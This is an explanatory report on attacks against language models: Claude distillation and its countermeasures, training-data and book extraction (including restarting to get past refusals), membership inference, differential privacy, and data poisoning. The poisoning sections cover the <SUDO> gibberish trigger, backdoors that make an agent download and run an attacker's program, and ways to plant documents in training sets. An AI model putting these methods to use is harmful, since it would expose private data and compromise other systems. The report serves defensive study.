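Providers monitor for extraction across many requests because a single request reveals little. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any analyst might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability that would be valuable for training.

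Legitimate users can produce some of the same signs. A company that uses a model to sort 50,000 invoices sends many nearly identical prompts on a single subject. Researchers who compare models may send the same difficult questions through several accounts. Resale networks also mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so blocking a whole network cuts off ordinary Claude users.

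As an alternative to blocking, Google has real-time defences that can make a student model trained on the answers perform worse. Unlike closing an account, this may not alert the attacker that he needs a new one. But the NSA, CISA and FBI report that some companies test the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer flagged by mistake may be less likely to check, and could use worse answers without knowing it.

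#### The October results

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic claimed that, with its new safeguards, distillers extracted 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its false positive rate was below 0.1%. The main new safeguard was a classifier that detects attempts to extract reasoning. According to CNN Chile, new accounts can also no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude, users who keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter limits, and since 24 September customers have had to pay for some of the requests that Anthropic blocks.

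This is the best evidence so far that interface controls can work at scale, but it comes from the company that runs them. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the total would miss any method that escaped the classifier. The figure also covers only reasoning on Anthropic's own platform, so it doesn't show how many distillers moved to other platforms or settled for ordinary answers. Anthropic expects attackers to adapt, and says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences.

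Anthropic claims that Zhipu tried to distil cybersecurity abilities from Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards degraded its results, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another laboratory. The newest model's stronger safeguards seem to have hindered Zhipu, but they did not end the campaign. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

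Some developers had to update their software to keep it working with Claude, and Anthropic reports that it turned away significant revenue. As with filters for prompt injection, even a low error rate can mean many wrongly blocked requests on a busy service. Anthropic charges for blocked requests only in areas where it estimates the error rate is below 0.1%, but some customers could still be charged for requests that were wrongly blocked.

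### Watermarks and contracts

A watermark could help an owner prove that someone has copied a model. The owner might secretly divide the vocabulary in half, in a way that depends on the previous word, and make the model slightly prefer one half. If ordinary text uses words from the preferred half 50% of the time and the model's text does so 55% of the time, 10,000 words from the model would include about 5,500 of them instead of 5,000. Chance would usually account for a difference of only about 50, so anyone who knew the division could easily detect the pattern. A copy trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference.

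A model can also carry a fingerprint, such as an unusual answer to a secret question that an independently trained model would be unlikely to give. If a competitor's model gives the same answer, the owner has evidence of copying. Watermarks and fingerprints can detect copying only after it has happened. A developer copying a model can weaken both by rewording its answers before training on them or mixing them with other data. A watermark may also slightly reduce the quality of the text that honest customers receive. Anthropic's "behavioral fingerprinting" is a different technique that identifies patterns in the requests sent to Claude.

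Evidence of copying is most useful if the model's owner can act on it. Anthropic's and Google's terms forbid unauthorised distillation, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that violations may lead to takedowns and legal action. That threat is serious for a company that signed up under its own name in a country where the provider can sue, but much less so for a reseller with a false identity and a stolen credit card. The terms also affect small firms that act openly. A firm that wants to train a cheap model on answers it has paid for must first check whether its contract allows it, and may have to buy the provider's own distillation service instead.

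## Getting training data back out of a model: the ChatGPT extraction experiment and its successors

Some attacks target the data a model learned from, which may include private letters, medical records or books, rather than copying the model's abilities as distillation does. In training-data extraction, an attacker makes a model output text or images that it memorised. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Both exploit information that training left in the weights, unlike leaks of documents that software adds to the input at run time, as in EchoLeak, or ordinary breaches such as an exposed database.

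### Why models memorise some records

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in the training texts. Most of what the model learns this way is general, for example that "sincerely" often follows "Yours". But the same adjustments can store a particular passage. A model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data.

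The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation because the token probabilities multiply. A model that gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99 will produce the whole passage 61% of the time, while one that gives each token 0.5 will produce it about once in a quadrillion attempts.

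Suppose the bank tunes its own model on 200,000 customers' letters. If one letter appears ten times, training pushes the weights towards it ten times as often as towards a letter that appears once. Experiments on open models have confirmed that repeated text is the easiest to extract.

Unusual records are exposed for a different reason. If Mrs Okafor's letter complains about an overdraft fee, the model could predict most of it from thousands of similar letters, and leaving hers out of the training data would change little. If she writes about a lighthouse she has inherited in Norway, the other letters help little, so the model predicts her letter noticeably better if it was trained on it. Membership inference detects that difference. Even so, a letter that appears only once in the training data may be too improbable for the model to repeat word for word.

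### The ChatGPT experiment

In 2021, researchers extracted training text from GPT-2, an early language model, but they had to search the web by hand to check each output and confirmed only about 600 memorised passages. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check. They started with nine open models whose training data is publicly available, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched that data for matches.

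They counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens were identical. To choose this length, they looked at news articles written after the training data was collected. Apart from direct quotations, these articles shared no run of more than 25 tokens with the training data, and the researchers doubled that number to be safe. Such matches made up between 0.16% and 1.44% of the tokens the nine models generated.

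OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers built a substitute from four public collections of web text, nine terabytes in all. They indexed it with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text, which lets a program look up a passage much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Building the index and running all the searches took three weeks on one large computer.

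At first, ChatGPT seemed to leak almost no training data. Only 0.02% of 50 million tokens matched the web text, a lower rate than for any of the other models. The researchers then found an unusual kind of request that made the model drop its conversational style and produce text resembling raw web pages, which raised the rate of memorised text about 150-fold. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and a bitcoin address.

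Nasr and colleagues examined 15,000 outputs from the attack and found that 16.9% of those they tested contained memorised personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers. This figure does not apply to ordinary ChatGPT answers. When an output contained something that looked like personal data, it was real 85.8% of the time, so an attacker could have trusted most of what they found.

The true amount of memorised text was probably larger, since the researchers could recognise only passages that appeared in their nine-terabyte collection. Of 494 outputs, they found 150 by searching the web by hand and 70 by searching the collection. They estimated that a richer attacker could extract about a gigabyte, but this assumes that ChatGPT's memorisation follows the same curve as a much smaller model's.

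The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack worked on no other commercial model they tried. They also took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already produced and gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a related OpenAI model that was not tuned for conversation completed 75%. A standard memorisation test would therefore have made ChatGPT appear to have memorised almost nothing, so developers need to run such tests on the model before they train it to behave as an assistant. Outsiders usually have no access to that version.

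### Memorised or merely predictable?

Short matches can be misleading because a good model can guess some text it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model correctly completed 7.54% of 10-token passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages outside it. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

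Their solution is to score similar texts that the model can't have seen and use the scores to set a threshold. For example, a tester who has 999 such texts and accepts a 1% false positive rate would claim memorisation only if a passage scored above the tenth-highest of them. If the texts are harder to predict for reasons other than being unseen, such as their subject, the threshold will be too low.

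Cooper and colleagues calculated memorisation thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ for Llama 3.1 70B on 50-token passages from books. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would count as memorised, but an attacker would need about 10²⁰ attempts to see it. They therefore call a passage extractable only if the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries. A memorised passage that is not extractable is safer for now, although an attacker may find a better way to prompt for it.

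### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model only the opening of a book and tried to extract the rest. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the same order. As a check, they tried the attack on a novel published after all four models were trained, and it failed on every model.

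The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter book. With two of the models, they first had to get past a refusal.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the text | Refused at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
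| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, since each comes from a single run with different settings. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more when they restarted at each chapter. Its low figure therefore partly reflects better refusals, and the model may have memorised much more.

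Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Most of the researchers' attempts on 13 books recovered 10% or less, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books, two of them still under US copyright. Famous books appear on the web in many copies and quotations, so these results are poor evidence of whether a model would reproduce a private letter that appeared once in its training data.

#### After fine-tuning

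Many providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can make the model output text from its original training data that it normally would not. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a creative writing task and tested them on books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.36% on average and never more than 26 words in a row.

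Fine-tuning models only on Haruki Murakami's novels led them to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that real books reactivated text the models had memorised earlier. More popular books tended to be better memorised, as one would expect if repetition aids memorisation.

These percentages are based on a looser standard than those in the Harry Potter table, because Liu and colleagues counted any match of five or more words and combined the results of 100 outputs for each excerpt. When they tested other authors' books, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Someone without the original could not have pieced most of these books together. *Coraline* was an exception, since long runs from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of it.

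Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. A German court found that memorised text inside a model can infringe copyright, and OpenAI appealed the ruling. The High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store its training data. If the German view prevails, blocking the output would not be enough to protect a developer, because the weights could infringe.

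### Membership inference

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model only on letters from customers who have fallen behind on their mortgages. Anyone who learns that Mrs Okafor's letter was in the training data also learns that she was behind, even if the model never repeats a word of it. To find this out, an attacker needs a copy of the letter or a close guess at its text, which her former husband might well have.

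The attack uses the model's loss on the letter, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. The simplest attack treats any record with a low loss as part of the training data. This often fails because a standard change-of-address letter has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it.

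A better attack compares the loss with what it would have been if the record had been absent. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) estimates this by training many reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without. It then calculates:

ratio = likelihood of the observed loss if the record was included / likelihood if it was absent

Suppose the bank's model has a loss of 2.1 on Mrs Okafor's letter about the lighthouse. Reference models trained on the letter have an average loss of 2.2, and those trained without it average 2.9. In both groups the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The observed loss is about 33 times as likely if the letter was in the training data. On a change-of-address letter, the model might have a loss of 1.10, where reference models average 1.10 with the letter and 1.12 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ratio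 is about 1.02, so the attacker learns almost nothing about whether that letter was in the training data, even though the loss is much lower.

Even a ratio of 33 can mean little if few of the candidates were in the training data. The attacker can be 97% sure about Mrs Okafor if half of them were, but only about 3% sure if one in 1,000 was. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar effect in experiments. When the proportions and thresholds were realistic and the model had not overfitted (learned its training examples too closely), the attack's positive answers went from almost always right to much less reliable. Standard methods against overfitting gave this protection without lowering the model's accuracy.

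#### Tests on language models

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies LiRA on a far larger scale than earlier work. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion weights. They measured the attack's success by AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random record from the training data higher than a random record from outside that data. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

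| Weights in the model | AUC after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack did little better than chance on two of the models, including the largest, and its success showed no steady trend with model size. Repeating the training data had a clearer effect. On a model with 44 million weights, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over all the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much. The bank's model could be more exposed than these pre-trained models if the bank trains it several times on its small collection of letters.

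Some earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8 for membership inference on language models, but they often took the training examples from before a certain date and the non-training examples from after it. An attack could therefore score well by recognising newer text, without detecting membership.

These results are reassuring, with some reservations. A model with a billion weights is small by current standards, and running the same attack on a leading model would mean training more than a hundred comparable ones. The computation this requires also protects the leading models from most attackers. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identifies the need for hundreds of reference models as a limit on LiRA's use. But an average result close to chance can hide a few records that are easy to identify, and these may be the unusual ones.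 Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how exposed a record was to membership inference and how easily they could extract it, so a developer has to test for both attacks.

#### Model inversion

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer features of its training data. Suppose a face-recognition model returns a name and a confidence score. An attacker can start with a blurred image and repeatedly change it to raise the score for "Okafor". The result may be a recognisable face, but it could be a blend of several training photographs, whereas extraction recovers an actual record. Hiding or rounding the confidence scores makes inversion harder, with the same drawback for honest users as in the loan example.

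### Keeping data out of training

A model can't memorise a record it never saw, so the first control is to collect and use less data. The OWASP AI Exchange advises organisations to ask whether they need AI for the task, whether they are allowed to use the data for it, and whether they can still honour people's rights to correct or erase their data. Those rights are difficult to honour after training, because deleting Mrs Okafor's letter from the bank's files does not remove its effect on the model's weights.

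The bank might decide to train its model only on the staff's replies, or to fetch customers' letters when it needs them instead of training on them. Fetching them keeps the letters out of the weights but exposes them to the injection attacks that worked on Copilot. A model trained on fewer complaints will also handle the rare ones less well.

#### Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes repeated records, which are the easiest to extract. It also saves computation, but its measured effect on memorisation can be small. Nasr and colleagues compared two sizes of Pythia, an open model whose developers trained versions with and without deduplication. Removing duplicates lowered the estimated number of memorised passages by 5% for the smaller model and hardly at all for the larger one. The share of output that was memorised rose, from 0.453% to 0.578% for the smaller model.

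The researchers blame deduplication that was too coarse. For example, if Mrs Okafor sends her bank three different letters that all quote her account number, a program that removes only identical documents will keep all three. The bank could search for repeated passages instead, but this takes more computation and would also remove standard wording that the model ought to learn.

#### Redaction

Redaction removes or replaces sensitive details before training. The bank could replace every account number with a marker such as "[account]", which would hardly affect the model's ability to draft replies. Names are harder to replace because the same letter may mention a customer, her husband and a street named after someone.

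Automatic redaction also misses some personal details. If each of the bank's 200,000 letters contains three identifiers and the program catches 99% of them, 6,000 remain. Simple patterns can miss an email address written with "AT" in place of the @ sign. Nasr and colleagues used a language model as well as patterns to find details written this way. A letter without identifiers can still reveal who a customer is if it describes something unique to them, such as a lighthouse they inherited.

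### Output filters

An output filter compares a model's answer with protected text and blocks the answer if they match. Liu and colleagues often ran into such a filter when they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returned an empty answer and a notice naming the book. These blocked answers lowered some of Gemini's scores. Developers can add a filter to a finished model without retraining it, and the filter protects against users coming across memorised text by accident.

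A filter can't remove memorised data because it acts after the model has produced the text. The weights stay the same, so anyone who steals or downloads them can run the model without the filter. Training a model to refuse does change the weights, but even this can leave most of the memorised text in place. Liu and colleagues compared the versions of Llama-3.1-405B that Meta published before and after training it to follow instructions. The original model reproduced as much as 92.0% of a book, by their loose measure. The instruction-trained version reproduced 10.5% to 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on other authors' work raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. That fine-tuning could not have restored the books if the instruction training had erased them.

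Filters that match text strictly also miss passages with a few changed words, and loosening the match blocks legitimate quotations. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the models often answered hundreds of requests without triggering a filter.

The bank's check for other customers' personal details is a filter of this kind. It works well for account numbers, since the bank has a complete list, but it would miss a retelling of Mrs Okafor's divorce. The list is also sensitive and needs protection. A filter may help an attacker with membership inference. If the bank's software blocked an answer because it matched a stored letter, and showed the user the reason, it would confirm that the letter was in the collection.

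### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

M produces a trained model, which varies from run to run because the training includes random noise. S could be all the models from which an attacker using a certain method would conclude that Mrs Okafor's letter was in the data. By the inequality, including her letter can multiply the probability of producing such a model by at most e^ε, apart from a very small extra probability δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

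If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.39. If an attack wrongly reports her letter as present 1% of the time when it is absent, it can detect the letter at most 7.4% of the time when it is present. An attacker who was 50% sure beforehand could therefore be at most 88% sure after a positive result. This still allows a good deal of membership inference in principle.

Extraction is different. Suppose a model trained without her letter had a one-in-a-billion chance of outputting her account number by luck. With ε = 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion, training on her letter would raise that chance to at most 7.5 in a billion. The limit holds for every attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

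The usual method is DP-SGD. For each record in a batch, the training program calculates how the record would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes, adds random noise, and updates the weights. The noise hides the contribution of any one record but has much less effect on what many records have in common.

#### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

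*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model of the same name, with one billion weights, that Google trained with differential privacy from the start (ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). Each update used about 518,000 sequences of text, with added noise whose standard deviation in any one direction was about 0.61 times the largest change a single sequence could make.

The team then tested for memorisation with about a million samples from the training data. They gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly or nearly. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier and later Gemma model without differential privacy showed some.

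The quality of the model suffered, as the team's comparison with two ordinary models shows. The figures are scores out of 100.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

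The team says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The largest loss is in general knowledge, perhaps because the training process handles a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found a loss of factual accuracy. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. Some of these gaps may have other causes, since VaultGemma used the data and training methods of the older Gemma 2.

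Training also took a lot of computation. According to the published settings, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 updates, roughly four times its 13-trillion-token dataset. Large batches are necessary because the noise matters less when each update adds up more records.

The guarantee also covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the team counts repeated sequences separately. If Mrs Okafor's account number appeared in three sequences, the limit for all three together would be e⁶, or about 403, instead of 7.39, so deduplication is still useful. The bank could instead treat all of a customer's letters as one record, but that would require more noise or a larger batch for the same ε.

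A cheaper option is to use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. The VaultGemma team warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised sensitive text during earlier training. That objection is serious for a company that releases a general model, but it matters less to the bank, whose main duty is to its own customers, as long as their letters enter the model only during fine-tuning.

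## Planting bad training data: the 250-document experiment

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds their own examples to a model's training data. The attacker may only want to make the model worse, or may want to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. A backdoor is harder to notice because a developer who tests the model will probably never type the trigger.

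In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) published an experiment that undermined the assumption that large models were fairly safe from such attacks. Researchers had measured the attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, and large models learn from so much text that most attackers could not plant even 0.1% of it.

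### Training 72 poisoned models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They usually used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. At that ratio, the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

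Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model trained on enough of these documents produces gibberish after the trigger. An attacker could put the trigger on web pages, and an assistant built on that model would output gibberish when it retrieved one.

The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded.

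With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for every model size by the end of training. In Anthropic's account of the study, the smallest model reached about 240 and the two largest between 400 and 500, so the extra clean text did not protect the large models. The attack failed with 100 documents. The poisoned models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

### A fixed count and a shrinking share

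The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens each on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Their share of the training data depends on the size of the model:

share = (250 × 1,680) / (20 × number of weights)

The last column of the table shows how many such documents an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the data, the share an earlier study of this kind of attack assumed.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
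|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

For the largest model, an analyst who assumed a 0.1% share would have overestimated the attacker's work about 620 times. The error grows with the model, because doubling the training data doubles the old estimate, while the number of documents needed in the experiment stayed the same. Developers who need more text also collect it from more places, which gives an attacker more chances to plant documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, but their evidence stops at 13 billion weights, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that leading models are much larger.

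The number of poisoned documents needed probably stays fixed because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Each poisoned document moves the weights a little towards producing gibberish after the trigger, and the clean documents contain nothing to move them back. Souly and colleagues also tested the pattern on a different behaviour. They took a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights, resumed its training from the halfway point, and taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. More examples were needed when many were in the same batch, perhaps because the model was then updated on poisoned data fewer times.

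The rule does not extend to an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned share ε. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

increase ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and the length of training. A fixed number of documents is a smaller fraction ε of a larger dataset, so for a given C and a, the general damage shrinks as the dataset grows.

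### Poisoning a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and often come partly from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on three kinds of example: harmless requests with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that contained the trigger and received a harmful answer. They wanted a model that would refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

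They fitted a formula to these results, in which n is the total number of examples and k the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, or about 34 out of 100,000. The researchers warn that many formulas would fit the data, so the exact numbers should be given little weight. They found a similarly flat trend when they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after the trigger. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to get above 80%, whether the total was 1,000 examples or 100,000.

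Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, only faint statistical traces of the instruction. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

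Their explanation is that the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model can learn to associate the German with listing numbers. The clean lists show the same task without the German, so only the name predicts the German. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 500 digits that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled examples of some other digits. It misread 9.8% of those other digits as 7 when they had the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, it misread 60.5%.

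A company could therefore test a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and later create the backdoor by mixing in its own clean data.

### Does the backdoor survive later training?

Before releasing a model trained on web text, a developer puts it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. They ran a small test on the models that switched to German, training them to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and in Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. The examples did not contain the trigger, so a developer who guesses the unwanted behaviour may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding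 its trigger.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour in models that operate a computer through typed commands. The trigger made the model download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The researchers poisoned only the web text, then trained the models on clean data to follow instructions, prefer safer answers and solve command-line tasks. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks that the attacker has to place where the model will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at Anthropic might type in an ordinary request.

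*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies poisoning without a trigger. The poisoned documents praised one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the researchers measured how much more often the trained model favoured that company.

| Study | Behaviour | Poison | Effect after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
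| Hu and colleagues | Runs the attacker's program when it reads an ordinary file path | 0.1% of tokens | 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of requests, for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights |
| Hu and colleagues | Runs the attacker's program when it reads the rare string | 0.1% of tokens | 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%, for the same sizes |
| Hu and colleagues | The same, with the rare string | 2,500 documents (0.0005%) | 1.4%, for one model with 4 billion weights |
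| Graf and colleagues | Prefers one company | 0.1% of tokens | 7.4 percentage points at 65 million weights, 2.6 at 1.3 billion |

Hu and colleagues reached the 92.7% figure by giving the model 32 attempts at each request and counting a success if any attempt produced the command. They also poisoned 0.1% of the training text, which is about half a million documents at the length implied by the third row. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the backdoor barely survived. They trained every model on the same amount of text, so the study doesn't show whether this kind of attack needs a fixed number of documents.

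The format of the poisoned documents mattered a great deal. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, like a manual or a note on a software change, produced the 92.7%, while sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but doesn't correct something the model has learned as a fact.

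Larger models kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models generally kept less of the bias. One possible reason for this difference is that a general opinion can affect ordinary answers, where post-training can change it, while a backdoor stays inactive until the trigger appears. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading ones.

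### Getting documents into the training data

According to Anthropic, the main limit on attackers was access to the data, not the number of examples they needed. An attacker who can guarantee that a developer will include one of his pages in the training data can just make that page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, describes two ways to poison a dataset. One, the split-view attack, exploits datasets that consist of web addresses rather than copies of the content. The attacker buys a listed domain whose owner has stopped paying for it and puts his own material at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets his version. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 400 million captioned images, at about $60 for some 40,000 images.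 This figure doesn't apply directly to language models, because their developers often work from stored copies of pages, which a new domain owner can't change.

In a frontrunning attack, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before someone takes the copy that developers will use. Volunteers may reverse the edit within the hour, but the copy still contains it. Souly and colleagues cite the 2023 study's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset, so the threat looked small when measured as a share of the training data. If 250 documents are enough, Wikipedia provides far more than an attacker needs.

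Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections, which appear on many more sites. They followed a planted comment through each stage at which it could drop out:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Of the web pages sampled, 3.4% had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the language and quality filters. The chance of getting a comment into the dataset through a randomly chosen page is therefore about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000. If he skips pages without comments, he would need only about 6,300 postings, based on the same figures.

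Posting 6,300 comments would not necessarily reproduce the 2025 experiment. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in that experiment had 1,680 tokens and consisted largely of gibberish. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. The researchers simulated the postings instead of attacking real sites, where moderators and spam filters might have stopped some of them. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, did not work because their content never appeared in the extracted text.

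The bank rated the difficulty of planting a backdoor in its provider's model as high, and should now lower that rating. "Moderate-high" seems fair. A few hundred documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few could plant something useful to a fraudster, such as false answers about fees, that would survive the provider's post-training. The new rating raises the likelihood from 1 point to 1.5, and the product from 3 to 4.5. RAND's researchers, who rank training data as the greatest overall risk, would probably lower the difficulty further.

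### The guidance of May 2025

The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance on these risks, *AI Data Security*, on 22 May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the guidance covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system receives). The guidance also sets out ten general steps.

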